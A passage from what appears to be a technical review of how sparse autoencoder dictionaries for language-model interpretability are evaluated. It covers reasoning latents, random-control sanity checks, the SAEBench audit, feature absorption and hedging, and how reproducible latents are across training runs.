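The last row shows that the annotators did not see patterns everywhere. The sentences in the other sets did have something in common, but just as much for random directions as for real coordinates. One reason is that sentences with similar activations tend to have similar content, so those at the far end of any direction are often alike. Another is that each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. Annotators gave one coordinate three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection.

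The samples are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals, but the gap between 14% and 80% is too large for that to raise serious doubt. An explanation should therefore remain accurate on text from a different source, and it should do better than explanations of random directions. This experiment tested coordinates, not latents, and latents did score higher than random directions in the early work on Pythia models. On some automated tests, however, dictionaries with nearly random atoms score almost as well as trained ones.

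### Latents for reasoning, or for the word "wait"

Several groups have looked for latents that represent reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text and choosing the latents whose activity differs most. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such words were enough to activate the latents.

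They studied 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and took the 100 latents with the largest difference in each. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each latent, often just three, into ordinary web text. A latent that represents reasoning should hardly respond to this. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of these latents became significantly more active.

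This range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. For the Gemma 3 models and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, between 23% and 66% of candidates showed an effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest effect, which makes a positive result more likely. But even the lower figures are high for latents that are supposed to represent reasoning.

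The researchers then examined 248 of the latents that had passed this test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent responded to, wrote non-reasoning text that fitted the guess, and paraphrased the reasoning that had activated the latent. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it raised the latent's activation to half its maximum, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of the maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds. None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

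A simplified model suggests why sparse dictionaries would favour such cues. Suppose that a cue word adds a vector of length 1 along one direction. The reasoning, which takes a different form in each text, adds a vector of about the same length spread over 100 other directions, with a typical value of 0.1 on each. All the directions are at right angles. The L1 penalty in the earlier shrinkage example shrinks every coefficient toward zero by up to 0.2. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8, but if the reasoning vector's values follow a normal distribution, only about 1% of its squared length survives.

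The study is strong evidence that a difference in activity does not justify the label "reasoning". It is much weaker evidence that these models have no internal representation of reasoning. Ma and colleagues' definition requires a single latent to respond to reasoning in any wording, but they acknowledge that the representation might be spread over many latents. A few counterexamples also count less against a latent if the same search would find them just as easily for a latent whose meaning nobody disputes, such as the one for Arabic script.

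### Searching thousands of latents

In a large dictionary, some latents will also appear to match a property by chance. If a researcher tests 32,000 latents against a property that none of them represents, and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, about 1,600 latents will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected latents that are false positives.

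The method creates a synthetic copy of each latent's values. The copies imitate the correlations among the latents, but the method generates them without using the labels, so they cannot add any information about the labels. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together, and each latent gets the score

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

If a latent tells the classifier nothing beyond what the other latents do, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore indicates how many useless latents have W at or above t. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest t for which

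(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested 512 latents from Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The 10% is an average over many hypothetical repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 latents could be false positives. The method also needs a good model of how the latents vary together. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, although latents are usually zero and never negative. The 512 latents were the most active of 32,768, which leaves out rarely active ones.

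The other 75% of the tested latents may still carry signal about sentiment, contrary to the paper's conclusion, because two latents with the same information can both fail the test when neither adds much to the other. Knockoffs also don't protect against real but misleading correlations. For example, the word "wait" is more common in reasoning text, so a latent for "wait" could correctly pass a test for association with reasoning.

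### What ablation and steering can show

Researchers have to change a latent's activation to learn whether the model uses it. A label that fits the latent's inputs may fail this test. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B with no simple pattern in its inputs, but activating it made the model produce words about reputation.

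If removing a latent changes the output as its label predicts, and removing other latents does not, the model was using what that latent contributed on those inputs. Shi and colleagues review an example from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% after Anthropic's researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing one refusal latent raised accuracy to 93%. The effect is large, but the researchers did not measure what else the suppression changed.

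An ablation may have no effect because other latents carry the same information, as they probably did in the aircraft classifier, or because the latent was already inactive. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a dictionary on a toy network that represented 22 known features. Every feature had a closely matching atom, but two of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present, even though their atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the feature's direction.

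In both cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂. One atom, +1, can represent this axis. Its latent is active when f₁ is present, but f₂ makes h negative, so the ReLU sets the latent to zero. Removing the latent then has no effect on f₂, although subtracting the atom from h imitates f₂ very well. The atom can therefore steer f₂, but the latent cannot detect f₂. In a small check on GPT-2, Bal matched 7 of 83 concepts to atoms, and one of the seven latents was never active on its concept.

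Steering shows that a direction can produce an effect, but the effect may appear only at strengths that normal inputs never reach, such as the strength used in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Cassano and colleagues that used latents to erase concepts from image generators. At a medium steering strength, between 45% and 100% of the activations had lengths outside the normal range. A vision-language model detected visible defects in 43% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% or 2% without steering.

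A drop in performance is also hard to interpret. When Ma and colleagues amplified a candidate reasoning latent, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. The latent may matter for reasoning, or the change may simply have been big enough to disrupt the model. It is therefore better to report effects at several strengths, including ordinary ones, along with changes in unrelated behaviour. Paulo and colleagues compare latents only at equal strength, measured by how far the model's predictions move. Otherwise, a strong enough intervention makes any latent look easy to interpret, because the model produces the same few words whatever the prompt.

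Even an intervention of ordinary size can create an unnatural combination of activation values. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* for experiments that copy one direction of an activation from one prompt to another. Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. The activations are (0, 0) on one prompt and (2, 0) on the other, so replacing the whole activation doesn't change the output.

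Copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the first activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the second coordinate, which is normally inactive, now affects the output. The diagonal appears to carry information that the model uses, but neither prompt alone activates that coordinate. Comparing this result with the result of replacing the whole activation reveals the problem.

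### Predicting an intervention

The most demanding test of an explanation is to predict the result of an experiment before running it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the explanation of the Dallas prompt passed such a test, but the explanation of addition only partly passed.

Shi and colleagues review a more systematic test that Anthropic published in May 2026. The researchers formed ten groups of three to five latents that had similar top examples but different effects on the model. A language model then had to identify which latent in a group would steer a given prompt. Given only the top examples, it scored 0.457, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Adding the later latents that each candidate influences improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the output words that each candidate promotes improved it to 0.355. Knowing which text activates these latents barely helped predict their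 effects, but the test covered only ten groups, which the researchers chose to be hard to tell apart by their examples.

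## Do standard scores separate learned features from random ones?

A high score is evidence that a dictionary has learned features only if dictionaries that have not learned them score lower. Researchers check this by planting known features in artificial data, fixing part of a dictionary at random values, or randomising the network that produces the activations.

### Planting known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the dictionaries had the right size and sparsity. Nobody knows the right values for a real model.

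When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. The four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%.

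Counting features this way gives rare ones the same weight as common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The dictionaries mostly recovered the common features, so they missed a smaller share of the activity than of the features.

The test is also hard. By a compressed-sensing rule of thumb, recovering the features takes roughly k log(d/k) dimensions. Here that is 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 101, slightly more than the 100 available. The same calculation gives about 980 for the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. But a shortage of dimensions alone cannot explain the failures, because TopK succeeded on otherwise identical data when the features were equally common.

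### Freezing part of the dictionary

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions and training adjusts the encoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random and training adjusts the atoms and the activation thresholds.

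On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The controls scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

Sparse probing selects the latents whose activations differ most between texts with and without a property, such as being in French, and trains a classifier on them. The figures above use one latent, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tries to change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, while preserving others, such as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the others.

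The results for BatchTopK, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, show how the controls differ:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

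Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not sufficient evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

No single control matches the trained SAE on every score. The frozen decoder reaches 0.69 on probing but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder reaches 0.73 on editing but does worse on probing. Across both Gemma layers tested and one layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three runs of each design.

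An edit that does nothing would average 0.5 on the editing scores, with 0 for making the change and 1 for preserving the rest. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a weak result. At the other two sites, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the controls' similar scores mean little.

Probing with five latents usually widens the gap. In the table, the frozen decoder's deficit grows from 3 to 5 percentage points and the soft-frozen decoder's from 6 to 13. Across all three sites and two SAE designs, the best control trailed the trained SAE by 2.6 to 7.1 points. Korznikov and colleagues call such gaps modest, but in the table the trained SAE's error rate is 15% and the best control's is 20%.

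The most important reply is that the controls also learn. With a frozen decoder, training still adjusts about 170 million encoder weights. These weights determine when each latent is active, and interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents are active. The frozen atoms were also drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they contained some information about the data.

Soft-frozen atoms can still learn a great deal about a feature. An atom can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any direction at right angles to it, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that second direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, which rules out close alignment but not this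 partial alignment.

Their own tests with stricter limits support this reply. The last row below uses atoms drawn uniformly at random.

| Required similarity to start | Possible similarity to a direction at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
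| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing scores get worse when the atoms can move less during training, so these scores do reflect what the atoms have learned. Scores for probing with one latent hardly change. The original criticism is therefore strongest for one-latent probing and automated interpretability.

### Randomising the network instead

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs normally, but on language models with randomised weights. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They tested how accurately written descriptions of 100 latents per dictionary predicted which tokens activated those latents.

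The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had overlapping scores. For the smallest model, the randomised version scored lower, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers. Scores did drop close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred.

A likely reason for the overlap is that even a random network produces a recognisable vector for a word such as "cat". A latent active only on "cat" is easy to describe correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about cats. The same applies to sparse structure in general. If an input x is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z with new directions. In toy experiments, sparse structure also survived random nonlinear layers.

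Heap and colleagues did find a measure that differed between trained and randomised models. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is 0 bits if the latent is active on only one token and 2 bits if its activity is spread equally over four. In trained models, entropy increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth. High entropy alone does not show that a feature was learned, because the latents in the test with changing token vectors also had it.

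Board games allow a stricter comparison because the moves determine the exact position. Researchers can check whether a latent is active when, for example, a knight is on f3. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure with SAEs in a trained chess transformer than in one with random weights. This test clearly distinguishes the two networks, but it may not carry over to language. Words already give a random language model sparse, meaningful inputs, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

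### A reference dictionary built from labels

For some language tasks, researchers know enough about the relevant properties to build a good dictionary directly. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) did this for a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that solve this task and three properties they use: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which name comes first.

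The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each property and approximates an activation as

average activation + u(indirect object) + u(subject) + u(order)

The vector for "Mary" as indirect object is the average activation over prompts where Mary has that role, minus the average over all prompts. The other properties vary independently of this name, so their effects average out.

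Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), the average for Mary is (3, 1) and the average for Alice is (1, 4). Subtracting the overall average gives the vectors (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 3) for Alice. To change Mary to Alice in the activation (3.5, 1.2), one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Alice's, which gives (1.5, 4.2). More than 80% of the time, such edits in GPT-2 led to the same prediction as inserting the activation from a prompt with the other name.

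Makelov and colleagues then tested how well SAEs could make the same changes. For each prompt, an algorithm chose a few latents to remove and add so that the activation came as close as possible to the target. The latents don't have to match the labelled properties, so an SAE with a different but useful set of latents can still do well.

SAEs trained on sentences from this task could be used to change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but this took more edits than with the supervised dictionary. The same SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse. This test therefore separates learned atoms from random ones, which one-latent probing barely does.

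SAEs trained on ordinary web text, the usual kind, often needed changes to 32 or more latents and did no better than the task SAEs with frozen decoders. But Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs much. A follow-up post, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (2024), reports that better-tuned task SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, with Gated SAEs ahead of the original design and TopK usually ahead of Gated. The later conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), also found Gated and TopK SAEs competitive with the supervised dictionary.

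Comparison with the reference dictionary also showed that SAEs can miss a property the model uses when another property has slightly longer vectors. One attention head used the names of both the subject and the indirect object, but the SAEs found many latents for indirect objects and few for subjects. The supervised vectors for subjects were slightly shorter than those for indirect objects. When the researchers shrank the indirect-object vectors in the activations, SAEs found more subject names.

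The main drawback of this method is that someone has to work out the relevant properties for each task. The evidence on names comes from one sentence pattern in a small model.

### Right direction, wrong activity

Even when the true features are known, comparing their directions with an SAE's atoms doesn't test whether its latents activate when those features are present. In Bal's toy network, 2 of the 22 latents with almost perfectly matching atoms in a good SAE failed to activate when their feature was present, as did 3 of 18 in a poor SAE. The paper's abstract reports a much higher failure rate of 77% for features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but that figure comes from an earlier run and includes many weaker matches.

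Among latents that became active, cosine similarity predicted how specific the effect of removing a latent was to its feature. The correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE but only 0.47 in the poor one, so similarity is least reliable for poor dictionaries, which most need checking. A remedy that takes little compute is to run the encoder on inputs that contain the feature and count how often the latent is active.

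Bal's test on GPT-2 small also found one atom that was the nearest match for 8 of 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The concept directions were estimated from a few prompts, so errors in those estimates, rather than the dictionary, may explain the shared match. Either way, a nearest match is weak evidence that a concept has its own atom.

### SAEBench and its audit

Researchers usually compare new SAE designs on SAEBench, a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its scores. Three are automated interpretability, sparse probing on five datasets, and causal editing. The other three work as follows:

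- Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets and more careful training of the classifiers.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) turns the experiment of Marks and colleagues on professors and nurses into a score. It measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears after removing the latents most associated with gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains classifiers for several professions, removes the latents that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the others.

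Chanin first repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds. For one-latent probing, the scores of two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, more than the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE in the table above. With five latents, this threshold was 0.012, well below the corresponding gap of 0.05. For sae-probes, it was at most 0.008. TPP was much noisier. With 50 latents removed, its threshold was 0.083, almost as large as its average score of 0.094.

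He then followed the scores during training. SCR and TPP scores computed by removing 500 latents fell as training progressed. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents. In these cases, the scores were measuring something other than dictionary quality.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known. He measured how well the SAEs' atoms matched the true directions and, separately, how well their latents' activity matched that of the true features. The second measure would detect silent latents.

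Sparse probing scores tracked the quality of the atoms well for features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. But the score stops improving long before the dictionary is right. Classifiers for single features that used 16 latents were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, although the average match between atoms and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

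At its standard setting, TPP barely correlated with atom quality (−0.03). SCR's correlation with atom quality was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary with the true directions and activity scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Automated interpretability and causal editing need real language, so this test could not cover them.

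### Which scores tell the difference

Chanin also made two damaged versions of a published Gemma-2-2B dictionary. One kept the encoder but shuffled the atoms, so each latent added the wrong direction. The other had a random encoder and random atoms, with thresholds set to give the same L0.

| Score | Original | Shuffled atoms | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
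| Sae-probes, five latents | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All six scores fell for the fully random dictionary, though the drop in TPP is hard to distinguish from noise. This is consistent with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, because their controls had one random part and one trained part. The fully random dictionary still scored 0.74 on probing despite having learned nothing, so a score can be misleading without a control.

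Shuffling the atoms made no difference to either form of probing or to automated interpretability. These scores test when latents are active, so they cannot show that the atoms are right. Causal editing and control of the names task do test the atoms. Only causal editing has clearly succeeded on a dictionary learned from ordinary text, and the soft-frozen control shows that partly learned atoms can be enough to match a trained SAE.

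Telling a good dictionary from a slightly better one is harder. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs three times each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between designs by clearly more than chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and causal editing. On several of the others, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs. Reconstruction separates close designs most cleanly, but in the artificial test of Korznikov and colleagues it did not distinguish a dictionary with 43% of the features from one with 7%.

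## Do different dictionaries recover the same features?

Dictionaries trained on the same activations often describe them with different latents, whether the dictionaries differ in size or only in their random initializations. If a network has one definite set of features and dictionary learning finds it, two dictionaries should largely agree. A larger dictionary might add features that a smaller one had no room for, but it should also include the smaller one's features. Researchers disagree about whether the differences mean that there is no definite set to find or that current training finds only part of it.

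### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues gave an early example of splitting. Their latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responded to tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens beginning with a capital "L". Such splitting does little harm, because anyone who finds both latents can combine them.

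Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent stops activating on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. The sparsity penalty alone can cause this. Let g and s be orthogonal unit vectors, with g the direction for "begins with S" and s the direction for the word "short". Since "short" begins with S, s never occurs without g. Suppose the activation is g on 30% of inputs, g + s on 10%, and zero on the rest.

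The obvious dictionary has the atoms g and s. An alternative has the atoms g and g + s, and its first latent computes ReLU((g − s) · h), which is 1 when h = g and 0 when h = g + s. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but their penalties differ:

| Activation | Share of inputs | Penalty with atoms g and s | Penalty with atoms g and g + s |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| g + s | 10% | 2 | 1 |
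| 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Training can move from the first dictionary to the second in small steps. If the second atom is s + δg, with δ between 0 and 1, the first latent's value on "short" falls to 1 − δ and the average penalty is 0.5 − 0.1δ, so every increase in δ lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues give this proof, which leaves the second atom with a length greater than one. If training rescales that atom to length one, its latent's value becomes √2 and the average penalty is about 0.44, still below 0.5. Under a penalty on the number of active latents, the atom's length doesn't matter, and the average penalty is 0.5 for the first dictionary and 0.4 for the second.

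In a toy experiment with four orthogonal features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, absorption appeared in that pair, but the autoencoder still recovered the other two features. Absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5% of its appearances, the general latent's value still fell to 0.67 whenever both were present.

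### First letters in Gemma

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by worked examples. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation at the word and compared each probe with the best-matching latent in each Gemma Scope dictionary. No dictionary did as well as the probes. Letter latents in very sparse dictionaries tended to be right when active but missed many words, while those in dictionaries with more active latents missed fewer words but were wrong more often when active.

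The latent for S that was inactive on "short" came from this experiment. The atom of the latent that replaced it has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the replacement was about five times as active on "short", so it added a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers removed the part of its atom along the probe's direction, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the spelling. The effect therefore came from the absorbed letter information, not from other information about the word.

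Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including TopK dictionaries on Llama 3.2 1B, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the letter latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates.

Matryoshka training makes early parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activation without the later ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews benchmark results in which this substantially reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on artificial data with a known hierarchy, and the ordinary SAE absorbed the parent feature while the Matryoshka version did not. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation* points out that a general-to-specific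 order does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same latents.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, it mixes parts of several features into one atom. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this problem to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

To see why, suppose the dictionary in the letter example has room for only one atom, with no penalty and no offset. The atom g reconstructs 30% of the inputs exactly and misses s on another 10%, for an average squared error of 0.10. The best single atom is about 0.96g + 0.29s, which is slightly wrong on both kinds of input but lowers the average error to 0.07. This latent would respond to S-words in general and would look correct to anyone reading its examples, but steering with it would also push the model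 towards "short".

Narrowing the dictionary worsens hedging and widening it worsens absorption, so no size avoids both. Matryoshka training may also reduce absorption while increasing hedging, because it requires a small part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation alone. *Feature Hedging* proposes a modified Matryoshka design for this reason.

### More latents than true features

Under an L1 penalty, splitting can continue even after a dictionary has a latent for every feature. For example, suppose a network has only two features, which are independent and at right angles, and their values on one input are 3 and 4. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single latent whose atom points along (0.6, 0.8) incurs a penalty of 5 and reconstructs the activation equally well. For an input with the values 4 and 3, yet another atom, along (0.8, 0.6), would give the lowest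 penalty. A dictionary with spare latents can therefore keep lowering its loss by adding atoms for particular mixtures of the two features.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, takes this argument to its limit. With enough latents, there is an optimal dictionary that gives every activation its own atom, except that activations on the same ray from the offset can share one. This extreme wouldn't occur in practice, because real dictionaries are far smaller than their training sets and a one-step encoder couldn't compute such a code. Still, it shows that splitting in larger dictionaries is not, by itself, evidence that the network has finer features.

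In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape, but nine latents, one for each combination, give a sparser description because only one is active at a time instead of two.

### Stitching dictionaries together and taking atoms apart

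Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that do not break down further. They tested the last two properties on eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

Stitching, a test of completeness, inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice, and the latent should replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary instead. The cosine similarity between atoms predicts fairly well which will happen. Latents with no match above 0.7 in the smaller dictionary usually improved reconstruction, and adding all such latents from a 1,536-latent dictionary to a 768-latent one lowered the squared error by almost 10%. One of them responds to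 the phrase "make sure". Its closest atoms in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3, and that dictionary's error was 22% higher on inputs where the latent was active than on other inputs.

So smaller dictionaries are incomplete, which fits the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. But they would also be incomplete if a canonical set of features existed and they held only part of it. The second test challenges the idea of a canonical set more directly. Leask and colleagues treated the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary as data and trained another SAE on them, which they call a meta-SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used about four per atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out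 of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

This is good evidence that atoms in large dictionaries share meaningful components, but weaker evidence that the network has no separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and the rest could include a component specific to him. A network might also place the direction for Einstein near those for scientists and Germans because it uses them in similar ways. The direction would then partly decompose even though it is a real unit.

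### The same data with a different random seed

The random seed sets a dictionary's starting weights and should not affect which features a method finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its atom were matched to the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

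Dictionaries with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents across runs, while dictionaries with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

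Leask and colleagues got a much higher figure for GPT-2. When they compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose attribute such high figures to smaller dictionaries and to the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty, which also gave more overlap in their own tests. Agreement fell as they added latents or allowed more to be active, and rose with longer training.

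In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured each latent's stability separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar atom appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The table also includes other designs trained on the same layer.

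| Design | Latents active | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The older design is the most reproducible but reconstructs activations less well than TopK at similar sparsity. Longer training makes TopK more reproducible, but about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

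Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable latents did, although the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a randomised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which automated interpretability often fails to do.

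### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

A latent that doesn't reappear in another run may be noise, or the two runs may represent the same part of the activation space with different atoms. For example, if some activations vary within a plane, one run might place three atoms in it at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can build any vector in the plane from at most two active latents. But the closest atoms in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so comparing individual atoms finds no match, and the runs' agreement is visible only when comparing the planes that the atoms span.

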